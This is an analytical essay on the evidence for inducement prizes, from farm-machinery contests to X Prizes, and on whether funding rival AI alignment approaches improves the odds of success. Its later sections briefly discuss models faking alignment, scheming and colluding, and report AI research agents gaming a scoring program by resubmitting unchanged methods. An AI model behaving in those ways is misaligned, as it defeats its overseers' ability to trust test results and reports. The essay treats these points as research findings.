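The one study, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011), examines the contests for farm machinery that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held at its annual shows. Between 1839 and 1939 the Society received 15,032 entries and made 1,986 awards. It usually announced its prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the machines, for instance by measuring the force needed to pull each plough. Brunt and colleagues sorted the entries into 12 categories of technology and compared them with more than 900,000 British patents.

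In simplified form, their model of the number of patents in a category in a given year is

patents = exp(a × log of prize money + b × medals + category + year + trend)

The last three terms allow for categories that always have many patents, years when patents rose in every category, and categories that were steadily growing or shrinking. The estimates of a and b then depend on whether a category had more patents than usual when it had prizes. If b is 0.077, each extra medal multiplies the expected number of patents by e^0.077, an increase of 8%.

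These terms cannot remove the effect of a sudden burst of progress. If a breakthrough in steam ploughs led the Society to offer a prize for them, patents would rise in the year of the prize, but the breakthrough would have caused both the prize and the rise in patents.

From 1856 to 1872, however, the Society awarded its prizes in a fixed three-year rotation: machines for tillage and drainage one year, machines for growing and harvesting crops the next, and machines for preparing crops and cattle feed the year after that. A category's turn therefore did not depend on how promising it looked at the time. Patents for threshing machines might rise every third year for some other reason, but patents in all the categories would be unlikely to rise in just the years when the Society offered prizes for them.

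The table shows the estimated effect of prizes on the number of entrants, on patents, and on patents that their owners later renewed. Renewal cost £50, so renewing a patent suggests that its owner thought it was valuable.

| Outcome | Period | Doubling the prize money | One more medal | One more gold medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 1839–1939 | +7% | +12% | +53% |
| Entrants | 1856–1872 | +12% | No clear effect | +144% |
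| Patents | 1839–1939 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Patents | 1856–1872 | +0.8% | +8% | +16% |
| Renewed patents | 1856–1872 | No clear effect | +18% | +23% |

Prizes clearly attracted entrants, but the evidence that they led to more inventions, as measured by patents, comes entirely from the 17 years of rotation, a small part of the century. Brunt and colleagues trust those years most because at other times the Society could have favoured categories that were already doing well. But that bias would have made the prizes look more effective than they were, and in the other years they look ineffective. The rotation may have given inventors more notice, or prizes may have mattered less in later decades, when inventors had other ways to learn what farmers wanted.

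The rotation made the prizes easier to study, but it was not necessarily the best way to run them, and the Society itself grew unhappy with it. In 1868 its journal carried a complaint that a good machine might wait two years for its turn, and in the 1870s the Society went back to choosing its targets.

### Medals and money

Brunt and colleagues concluded that medals encouraged innovation more than money did. But their estimates compare one more gold medal with a doubling of the prize money, and the extra medal is the rarer change. The Society announced only 16 gold medals in the whole century, six of them for harvesting machinery, where American manufacturers were well ahead. It also tended to offer money in the same categories, and when the model accounts for that money, the estimated effect of a gold medal on entry over the whole century falls from 53% to 22%, an effect that could be due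 to chance. The estimated effects of medals on renewed patents also become too uncertain to rely on.

The prize money was also small, covering on average about a third of the price of a single machine. Manufacturers complained in 1848 that even the winners did not recover their expenses. The study therefore does not show what effect a prize large enough to pay for the research would have had.

A medal was worth money because a manufacturer could advertise the Society's approval to farmers, so the results don't show that inventors cared more about honour than income. Cash prizes seem to have worked in the same way, since doubling their number raised entry by 23% but making them larger did not increase it. The Society also protected the value of its approval by refusing to reward poor machines. In 1877 it withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because none of the entries worked well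 enough, and the following year it gave the medal to an improved version of an American machine.

A modern sponsor could copy this if it has a good reputation and the winners have something to sell. A mathematician with a new theorem has no customers to impress with a medal, although the medal might help with their next job application.

### Did inventors only move from other work?

Some of the extra patents may have come from inventors who would otherwise have worked on a different kind of machine. Brunt and colleagues checked for this. Of the 705 people who entered contests during the rotation, 454 entered more than once, and 95 of those switched category. They were not significantly more likely to switch into a category when it had a prize.

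Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the contests. Brunt and colleagues suggest that these inventors learned from the list of prizes which machines were in demand. This is possible, but it would be a little surprising if prizes affected people who did not compete for them about as much as those who did. Something else may have raised patenting in those years.

The 2011 version concluded that redirected work could not explain the rise in patents. Sources differ on the wording of the published article's abstract. The blog post *Economics of Innovation* (2012) quotes the same claim, while a bibliography's entry for Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) has the weaker claim that redirected work explains part of the rise but not all of it. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because a study with 95 people who switched could easily miss a moderate shift.

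Inventors could also have changed when they patented rather than what they worked on. Suppose a category would normally produce 10 patents a year, but in each of the two years before its turn for prizes, one inventor delays a patent until the prize year. The numbers over the three years become 9, 9 and 12. The prize year has a third more patents than each of the others, but nobody has invented anything extra. Brunt and colleagues accepted that such delays might have inflated their results. They also said the results might be too low, because inventors patented only 18% of the machines they entered.

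### Khan's case for patents

The economic historian Zorina Khan reached a much less favourable conclusion about another British society's prizes. In *Prestige and Profit* (2017), she examined several thousand inducement prizes that the Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850, and matched them with patent records and the applicants' biographies. Inventors whose work had market value usually patented it and ignored the prizes. The fields where the society gave prizes were also less likely to produce important technology later.

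Economists call this adverse selection, because the prize attracts the least valuable inventions. Suppose an inventor can choose between a guaranteed £50 prize and a patent that costs £120, roughly what an English patent cost in the mid-nineteenth century. Anyone who expects to earn more than £170 from the patent will choose it, and the prize committee will see only the other inventions.

The society eventually described its efforts as "futile" and began campaigning for better patent laws instead. In her broader survey, *Inventing Prizes*, Khan argues that schemes in which officials or committees reward inventors had many faults, and that some may be unavoidable when the market does not set the reward. Candidates for a prize have to persuade a committee that their invention is useful, instead of persuading customers as a patent holder must.

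The two societies had different rules, which may explain much of the disagreement. For a long time the Royal Society of Arts refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to give up valuable patent rights to win its prizes. The Royal Agricultural Society let inventors have both. Khan's evidence is a good reason not to make inventors choose between a prize and a patent, but it does not show that prizes add nothing when inventors can also get patents. It is also less relevant to inventions with no market, such as a vaccine for people who cannot pay, because a patent on them would be worth little.

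### More rivals and the best result

Online programming contests give economists many more cases to compare. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) uses data from 9,661 software contests run by the company TopCoder. An earlier version, *Parallel Search, Incentives and Problem Type*, describes 645 problems and groups of 15 to 20 programmers. On average, about 15 groups worked on each problem, so the researchers could compare results on the same problem between groups with more and fewer rivals.

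"Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests" (2011) found that adding rivals made the average contestant try less hard, as contest theory predicts. But each added rival also gave the sponsor another chance of an exceptional entry, and for the more uncertain problems this benefit outweighed the loss of effort.

To see why uncertainty matters, suppose a contest grows from 10 people to 20, and everyone's average score falls by two points because they try less hard. If scores follow a bell curve, the best score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean with 10 people and 1.87 with 20, so the extra entries add 0.33 standard deviations. On a routine problem with a standard deviation of three points, that adds one point, which is less than the two lost to lower effort, so the best score falls by one. On an uncertain problem with a standard deviation of 10 points, it adds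 3.3 points, so the best score rises by 1.3.

The study's main weakness is that the fall in effort is inferred from scores, which measure what contestants produced rather than how hard they worked. Stronger programmers might also have chosen the contests with fewer rivals. The later study by Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti found that only the most skilled contestants did better against more rivals. Its 2,796 contestants could not choose their contests because, according to Harvard Business School's summary, the organisers assigned them at random.

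All of these contests had problems that programmers could solve and organisers could score. The principle should carry over to problems with no known solution, but the size of the effect may differ, because adding a sixteenth research group to such a problem is quite different from adding a sixteenth programmer to a contest.

### One large prize or several smaller ones

A sponsor can also change how it divides the money. In a field experiment with a life sciences company, Graff Zivin and Lyons (*The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*) compared giving the whole prize to the best entry with sharing the same total among the ten best. The single prize produced more novel work.

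This makes sense if a single prize rewards risk-taking. Suppose the prize money totals $10,000. A contestant can submit a safe idea that will certainly come fifth, or a risky one that has a 10% chance of coming first and will otherwise finish outside the top ten. With ten prizes of $1,000, the safe idea earns $1,000 and the risky one earns $100 on average. With a single prize, the safe idea earns nothing and the risky one earns $1,000 on average.

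The experiment varied the prize structure while keeping the total prize money the same, so it provides better evidence of cause and effect than the historical studies can. But it was only one contest, and novel ideas are not always useful. Rethink Priorities concluded from a wider set of studies that no way of dividing the money is clearly best, although several prizes may work better when the same people compete in a series of contests, because they give losers more reason to come back.

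### The Automotive X Prize

Large modern prizes are too few and too varied for this kind of comparison, so researchers have mostly studied them one at a time. *Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) followed the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize, a $10 million contest for clean cars, through observation, interviews and surveys. According to MIT News, a car had to travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol, and a manufacturer had to be able to produce it on a commercial scale.

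Murray and colleagues compared the contest with what economic theory and policy documents said about prizes. The organisers found the specifications complicated to write, whereas theorists usually assume that the sponsor can simply state its goal. The teams' incentives also differed from those in the theory, which treats prizes mainly as a substitute for patents. Theorists had paid little attention to the work of running a contest fairly.

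The second part of the goal shows why the specifications were difficult. Engineers can measure a car's fuel consumption on a track, but someone has to judge whether a company could sell thousands of the cars. Three teams shared the prize in 2010, and none of their cars reached the mass market. The contest produced very efficient cars, but the study had no comparison group, so it does not show how many of them engineers would have built without the prize.

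### Prizes that took decades or had no winner

The Google Lunar X Prize, announced in 2007, offered $30 million in prizes to private teams that could land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back video. The organisers extended the deadline several times, but no team had launched by the final one in March 2018. An Israeli team continued without the prize and crashed its craft on the Moon a year later. The team had spent about $100 million, five times the $20 million first prize.

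The sponsor kept most of its money, but the teams and their backers had spent years on the attempt. Some of that work proved useful, since at least one competitor later won a NASA contract for lunar deliveries. So whether anyone won a prize is not a reliable sign of whether the prize had an effect.

Competitors in successful contests also tend to spend more together than the prize is worth. Brunt and colleagues note that the 26 teams in the contest for private spaceflight spent over $100 million in total for a $10 million prize. Rethink Priorities guesses that large inducement prizes typically attract two to ten times their value in private money, although it did not check the figures behind this range. Sponsors benefit from this spending and often present it as an advantage, but it is still a cost to society, and much of the money may fund similar failed attempts.

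The original longitude prize succeeded, but slowly. Parliament offered up to £20,000 in 1714, and John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s after decades of work. A bitter dispute over the conditions delayed much of his payment until 1773. According to Harvard Business School's summary of Burton and Nicholas's 2017 study, the government also made progress payments, and inventors were free to patent their work. The most famous inducement prize was therefore partly a grant programme, which makes it hard to say how much the prize itself contributed.

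The modern Longitude Prize also took longer to win than planned. Belleflamme (2014), in *To induce innovation, should we praise the prizes?*, wrote about the £10 million prize in the year it opened. It was for a cheap, quick test to help doctors avoid prescribing antibiotics unnecessarily. The organisers had hoped for a winner within about five years, but there was none until June 2024, when a Swedish company won £8 million for a test that identifies a suitable antibiotic for a urinary infection in under an hour. The test should be useful, but it covers only one type of infection, and other companies were developing rapid tests without the prize.

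A much older prize failed because the science it required did not yet exist. In 1852 the Royal Agricultural Society offered £1,000 for a fertiliser as good as Peruvian guano at about £5 a ton, according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation. The goal was clear and the market obvious, but nobody won. Guano was valuable partly for its nitrogen, and chemists did not learn to make nitrogen fertiliser from the air on a large scale until the early twentieth century. A larger prize might have attracted more chemists, but it would probably not have brought the discovery forward by fifty years.

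### Topics that grow after a recognition prize

Recognition prizes may influence what other scientists choose to study, even though they do not set a goal. Rethink Priorities gives most weight to a 2021 study by Jin, Ma and Uzzi of 405 scientific prizes, which were awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. Jin, Ma and Uzzi matched topics whose leading scientists had won a prize with similar topics that had no winner, and compared how much each grew afterwards.

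In the five to ten years after a prize, the winning topics had 40% more publications, 33% more citations, 37% more newcomers and 55% more established researchers than the comparison topics. The study covers almost every recognition prize of the period, so these large effects do not depend on a few famous cases.

However, it has the same weakness as studies of inducement prizes. A committee of experts may recognise that a topic is about to grow quickly before the number of papers rises, and matching topics by past growth cannot correct for this. More papers on one topic may also mean fewer on another. Rethink Priorities describes a separate study in which scientists who worked on subjects close to a prizewinner's received fewer citations after the prize. The attention given to the prizewinner made up for this loss only in fields that had previously received little attention.

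An inducement prize can also change scientists' later work. In a 2021 dissertation, also described by Rethink Priorities, Sigurdson compared scientists who took part in DARPA's 2005 desert race with similar scientists who did not, more than 1,600 people in total. Over the next ten years, participants had 31% more co-authors a year and were more likely to work with people from other disciplines. Scientists who join a large team to build a car may already have been more sociable, although the comparison accounted for their earlier careers. Having more co-authors also does not necessarily mean doing better research.

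### Why hard conceptual problems are missing

A sponsor can be fairly confident that a well-publicised prize will attract entrants, and there is good evidence that prizes can draw researchers to a topic. It is less clear that prizes produce more or better inventions, since the best evidence covers farm machinery over 17 years. More rivals probably reduce the average contestant's effort, but may still improve the best entry. Gök (2016), in *The impact of innovation inducement prizes*, warns that badly designed prizes can be ineffective or even harmful, so the average result of past prizes would be a poor guide to the next one.

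Most of the contests that researchers have measured were for things that competent people already had some idea how to make. A manufacturer could improve a reaper within a year or so, and a judge could try it in a field. A hard conceptual problem may need a new theory, and nobody may know at the start what a solution would look like. A team might work on it for ten years with nothing to show, and an economist who counted the team's patents or papers would learn very little about whether it was getting closer to a solution.

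Even a large effect would be difficult to detect. Suppose a certain kind of problem has a 1% chance of being solved each year, and a prize doubles that chance. Over ten years, researchers would solve about 10% of the problems without prizes and 18% of those with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, an economist would need about 240 problems with prizes and 240 comparable ones without. Rethink Priorities reports that the consultancy McKinsey listed only 219 large prizes worldwide in 2009, including recognition prizes.

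## Whether funding rival alignment approaches raises the chance of success

AI alignment is a hard conceptual problem of the kind that studies of prizes have mostly missed. A funder who doesn't know how to solve it could pay for several alignment approaches at once, but this raises the chance of success only if five things are true:

1. Nobody can tell in advance which approach will work.
2. The approaches will not all fail together.
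3. Someone can recognise a working approach in time.
4. There are enough people and computing power to run several approaches.
5. AI developers would adopt the result.

The first is the easiest to accept. OpenAI concedes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable", and it has no obvious reason to understate its confidence in its own methods. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) go further in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, counting the choice between research directions among the tasks at which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their examples of poor scientific judgement is the aether, a supposed medium for light waves that physicists widely accepted in the nineteenth century without good evidence.

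Some approaches may be much more promising than others. If the favourite has a 30% chance of working, four others have a 5% chance each, and all the outcomes are independent, funding all five gives a 43% chance that at least one works. The other four together add 13 percentage points, which may or may not be worth their cost.

### Four approaches and what they assume

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to produce output that people rate highly. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner, on the theory that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. In representation engineering, researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others have proposed Scientist AI, a system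 that would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals of its own.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) checks these four approaches and three other techniques against seven failure modes, which are conditions in which a technique has a real chance of failing to provide safety. The table restates its findings for the four approaches as assumptions. "Yes" means that the approach depends on the assumption.

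| Assumption | Human feedback | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models do not learn early on to fake good behaviour | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Checking a piece of work is much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AI abilities do not grow too far or too suddenly | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
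| Training on one narrow bad task does not corrupt a model's behaviour in general | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems do not collude with one another | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Developers will accept a large cost for safety | No | Unclear | No | Yes |

The study includes two approaches closely related to human feedback. One replaces the human raters with an AI system that follows written principles, and the other uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three depend on the first five assumptions in the table, so funding all of them would give little protection if one of those assumptions were false. Debate and representation engineering are a better pair to fund, because the only assumption both clearly need is that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

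That assumption is the most important one because six of the seven techniques depend on it. If it is false, funding all six would not help. Scientist AI does not depend on it, so it may be worth funding even if its chance of success is fairly low.

Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and the entries are their own judgements rather than measurements. The number of failure modes is also a poor guide to how likely a technique is to fail. A technique with five independent failure modes, each with a 2% chance of occurring, is much safer than one with a single failure mode that has a 40% chance. Dung and Mai also count iterated amplification, in which a person repeatedly breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, among the techniques with the fewest failure modes, despite warning that it may be open to deception and collusion.

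Defence in depth protects one AI system with several techniques at once, so that each can catch what the others miss. Like a set of rival approaches, it gives much less protection if the techniques tend to fail together. It also requires techniques that developers can combine, and Scientist AI, for instance, would need a different kind of system from the ones they now train. A funder can still gain from techniques that don't combine by keeping one in reserve. If models trained in the usual way began to resist being shut down, for example, developers would want another way of training them.

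When the magazine Foom reported on the paper, a reader on the LessWrong forum objected that correlations between failures do not matter if the threat is an intelligent adversary, because the adversary can make unrelated failures happen at the same time. The article's writer accepted the criticism. This is a strong objection to relying on layers of protection around a system that is already misaligned, since the system could wait until every layer was weak. It is a weaker objection to funding rival lines of research, because an AI system cannot choose which theory of alignment is true. But the objection would apply again if developers used the same AI system to research every approach.

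### False passes

The Manhattan Project could test implosion by exploding a bomb in the desert. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers have no equivalent test, because nobody can safely put a very capable system in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers must rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal activity, and then judge how much these reveal. A false pass is an approach that passes the available test but does not work.

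Suppose each approach has an independent 10% chance of working, and a test passes every approach that works and 20% of those that don't. Each approach then has a 28% chance of passing, made up of a 10% chance that it works and an 18% chance (0.9 × 0.2) that it passes without working. With five approaches, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.72^5, or 81%. If developers choose at random among those that pass, the one they adopt has a 36% chance of working (10/28).

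| | Developers adopt something that works | Developers adopt something that does not | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approach | 10% | 18% | 72% |
| Five approaches | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Ten approaches | 34% | 62% | 4% |
| Five approaches and a second, independent test | 38% | 14% | 48% |

Going from one approach to five nearly triples both the chance of adopting one that works and the chance of adopting one that does not. With a perfect test, five approaches would give a 41% chance of success, 12 percentage points higher than with the imperfect test. The gap comes from cases in which a working approach exists and developers instead choose one that passed the test but doesn't work.

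Whether funding five approaches is better than funding one depends on what developers do when no approach passes the test. If they would wait, funding more approaches mostly leads them to adopt one instead of waiting, without making the adopted approach any more likely to work. Adoption is worth the risk only if the harm from a failure is less than 56% (10/18) of the benefit from a success. If a failure could be catastrophic, the harm would probably be far greater than that. Funding five approaches would then be worse than funding one, and refusing to rely on the test would be better than either.

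If developers would deploy their systems anyway, funding five approaches instead of one lowers the chance that they deploy a system without a working method of alignment from 90% to 71%. False passes add no harm in this calculation, because they only replace deployments that would also have been unsafe. In practice they could add some, since developers who think they have solved the problem may monitor a system less closely or give it more power.

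Real developers are probably somewhere in between. On these numbers, funding five approaches instead of one makes an unsafe deployment less likely if developers would go ahead without a passing approach more than 64% of the time, and more likely if they would do so less often. Competition between companies makes developers less likely to wait, so it strengthens the case for parallel funding, although it makes the overall situation more dangerous.

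The last row of the table adds a second test with the same 20% error rate but independent errors. This raises the chance of adopting an approach that works from 29% to 38% and cuts the chance of adopting one that does not from 52% to 14%. Doubling the number of approaches instead raises the chance of adopting one that works by less, and it also raises the chance of adopting one that does not. A funder with five approaches and one mediocre test should probably spend the next grant on better tests.

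It would be hard to find a second test whose errors were independent of the first test's errors. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each of which suggests that a new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, together they prove much less than they seem to.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and each study always gives a reassuring result if the model is honest and does so half the time if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the theory they share is wrong, and every study would then be reassuring even for a scheming model, the chance of scheming after ten reassuring results is still about 9%.

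The 20% false-pass rate is invented. Nobody knows the real rate for any alignment test, but there is evidence that it is not close to zero. After its models had been involved in security incidents during testing, the AI company Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for that behaviour. Adding tests after a failure is sensible, but it works only while developers can survive the failures.

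### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched the Alignment Project, a broad set of alignment grants, in July 2025 with over £15 million. According to the institute's *How to apply*, researchers had six weeks to submit their first proposals. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then, governments, companies and charities had brought the fund to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

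The projects cover mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields, and the institute highlights three of them. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is working on Scientist AI. A group of economists led by Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, for example by deciding what a system remembers. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict.

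Of these three, only Scientist AI is clearly a complete alignment approach. More predictable training would be useful but not enough to align a model. The Alignment Project is therefore partly a set of parallel approaches and partly a collection of components that other approaches might use. This mix is reasonable to fund, but a funder should not calculate the program's chance of success as though any one of the 60 projects could solve the problem.

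The institute assessed every submission for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team. Each of these criteria applies to a single proposal, so a panel could score all 800 accurately and still choose 60 that depended on the same assumption. The wide range of fields makes this less likely, but projects in different fields can still share an assumption, for instance that a method tested on small models will also work on large ones.

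The institute's February announcement and the government's press release, DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, both said that applications for another round would open in the summer of 2026. But by August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. The later page is probably more reliable, so the second round seems not to have gone ahead as planned, though the page doesn't give a reason. If the obstacle was a lack of money, that may soon change, since The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government plans to give the institute another £120 million.

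Down-selection requires more than one round of grants. Without a second round or an equivalent, the 60 projects may each produce a paper and then have to find another funder.

OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), enough for about 12 projects of average size. It gave two main reasons. First, outside researchers can test assumptions and explore theories that do not fit any one company's plans. Second, if today's dominant methods stop working as models improve, the field will need "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" to be already under way. The second reason is almost the same as the argument for funding an approach that does not share the others' assumptions. OpenAI also said that its money did not influence the choice of projects. A company with such influence might prefer research that resembled its own.

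### Parallel trials by AI researchers

Parallel research becomes much cheaper if AI systems can do it. In an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked the company's model Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in smaller models, one at a time. The faults included deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

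For each fault, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read one another's results and build on them. On each test, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method had closed:

(score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

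The overall score was the geometric mean of the results on three to five tests, so a method that showed no improvement on even one test scored zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, while one that closed 50% on all three would score 50%. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

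Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents cost at most $960 for 48 hours, not counting training compute. One human researcher, paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours, could cost $1,200. The study paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven.

The comparison with human researchers favored Claude. In Anthropic's summary, Claude closed 85% of the deception gap, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Claude's best method for deception did only about 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison, and they suggest that AI agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

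The agents made many attempts but tried few different approaches. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique that draws on earlier research. On power-seeking, 95% used one family of training methods. Chen and colleagues found no link between the breadth of the agents' ideas and their scores. This makes sense for faults that a known technique can correct, where persistence matters more than variety. It is weak evidence about problems for which the popular technique rests on a false assumption, because 150 versions of that technique would all fail.

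Sharing results seems to have helped in a test on sycophancy. Agents that could read one another's findings closed 23.3% of the gap, compared with 17.1% for agents that could not. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance.

A good test was also essential. When the agents optimised for only one public test, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, trying to get a better score through random variation.

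Running many cheap trials requires a much more accurate test than running a few expensive ones. Suppose an agent makes 150 independent attempts at a hard problem, each with a 0.1% chance of working, and the test wrongly passes 1% of failures, which would be very good for choosing among five serious approaches. There is an 81% chance that at least one attempt passes, made up of a 74% chance that developers adopt one that does not work and a 7% chance that they adopt one that does.

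Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to check, which includes much of the work on rival alignment approaches. Bowkis and colleagues think that using AI agents to do such research could make it harder to trust. People would train the agents to produce results that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors would tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes.

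Using models from different companies would help only partly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12 AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. The experiment tested programming rather than alignment research and had not yet been peer reviewed, but a funder should be cautious about counting five AI research teams as five independent attempts.

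In a final experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, designed training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's data closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is promising, but the score came from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve on. The result does not show that 60 hours of trials can replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

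### The case for fewer, larger teams

Money for alignment research has become much easier to find. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety and related work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It also says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, a new team may have to recruit from an existing one, so funding a new approach could weaken another.

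Suppose a field has 12 senior researchers, and a team with all 12 has a 30% chance of success. If the funder splits them into three teams of four with independent approaches, each team needs more than an 11% chance for the split to raise the overall chance of success. If a team's chance is proportional to its size, each has 10%, and the three together have 27%, slightly worse than one large team. If four people have half the chance that 12 do, each team has 15%, and the three together have 39%. If a team of four is too small to make much progress and has only a 4% chance, the three together have 12%. So the decision depends largely on whether alignment research needs a large team, and there is little evidence on this.

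Resolution, a non-profit research organisation, argues that funding rival alignment approaches raises the chance of success. It wants to bring together a critical mass of excellent researchers who communicate closely and have plenty of computing power, because it thinks AI companies work faster than academics and small non-profits. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Resolution began in June 2026 and announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving in July. Of this, $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. The grant is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

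Some research is also difficult for independent researchers because it requires the most advanced models and a great deal of computing power. OpenAI points out that companies like itself can do this work. A funder can offer outsiders computing credits, as the Alignment Project does, but credits do not give them access to an unreleased model or control over how a company trains it. If a promising approach requires changing how a frontier model is trained, only a few well-connected teams may be able to test it properly.

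Short deadlines are another argument for concentrating funding. Coefficient Giving thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and new organisations take time to hire people and make plans. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, while the Alignment Project took more than five months from its application deadline to announcing the awards. A deadline is normally a reason to run approaches in parallel, and it still is for approaches that already have good teams. But a new team that needs two years to become productive adds little if the deadline is three years away.

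These arguments support large teams more than they support a single approach. Resolution itself plans to work on several research areas that inform one another, and it has a small budget for grants to other researchers. Coefficient Giving's funding for other organisations includes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. A funder could reasonably back three or four strong organisations with different assumptions, instead of one organisation or 60 small projects.

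A single large organisation can share results easily, but its researchers may adopt its leaders' assumptions. The funder could reduce this risk by giving a small part of the money to outsiders who think the organisation is wrong. It could also recruit from fields that have supplied few alignment researchers. Coefficient Giving has committed an initial $10 million to an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. If this attracts people who would not otherwise have joined the field, a new approach need not take researchers away from existing ones.

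### Whether developers would adopt the result

An alignment approach that works is of little use if AI companies don't adopt it. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for whatever money, time or performance developers give up to make a system safe. Their extreme example is a rule against building AI systems more capable than those of 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but many developers would refuse to give up the benefits of better ones.

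Cost can therefore reverse the ranking of two approaches. Suppose one has a 30% chance of working but only a 20% chance that developers would adopt it if it did, and another has a 10% chance of working and a 90% chance of adoption. The first has a 6% chance of solving the problem in practice, and the second has 9%. If further research made the first approach cheap enough to raise its chance of adoption to 60%, its overall chance would rise to 18%, making it the better choice.

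Dung and Mai think this is the main weakness of Scientist AI, because such systems would probably be much less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future. Scientist AI depends least on the other approaches' technical assumptions, but it is also among the approaches that companies are least likely to use. Several approaches that put companies at a competitive disadvantage can also fail together because companies don't adopt them, even if their scientific assumptions are completely different. Dung and Mai suggest that public programmes, which face less commercial pressure, could pursue these approaches, and that governments could make companies more willing to accept the disadvantage.

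OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all support the Alignment Project, which may help its researchers get noticed by them, but this support does not commit the companies to using the results. A funder could ask developers early how much extra cost or delay they would accept, then pay for work that brings an approach within that limit. Debate is a good candidate because its cost depends partly on whether a small amount of debate training is enough, which researchers could test now.

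## Which alignment problems suit prizes

People have offered cash prizes, usually small ones, for alignment research since 2017. Entrants in the early contests submitted ideas, which the organisers had to read and judge. Some later contests required results that a computer could score.

### Paying for ideas

The AI Alignment Prize ran from 2017 to 2019 and rewarded good recent work on alignment without naming a particular problem. All but the last column of the table comes from LessWrong's summary of the contest.

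| Round | Entries | Winners | Prize money | Prize money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

LessWrong gives the total as $50,000, but the four rounds add up to $60,000.

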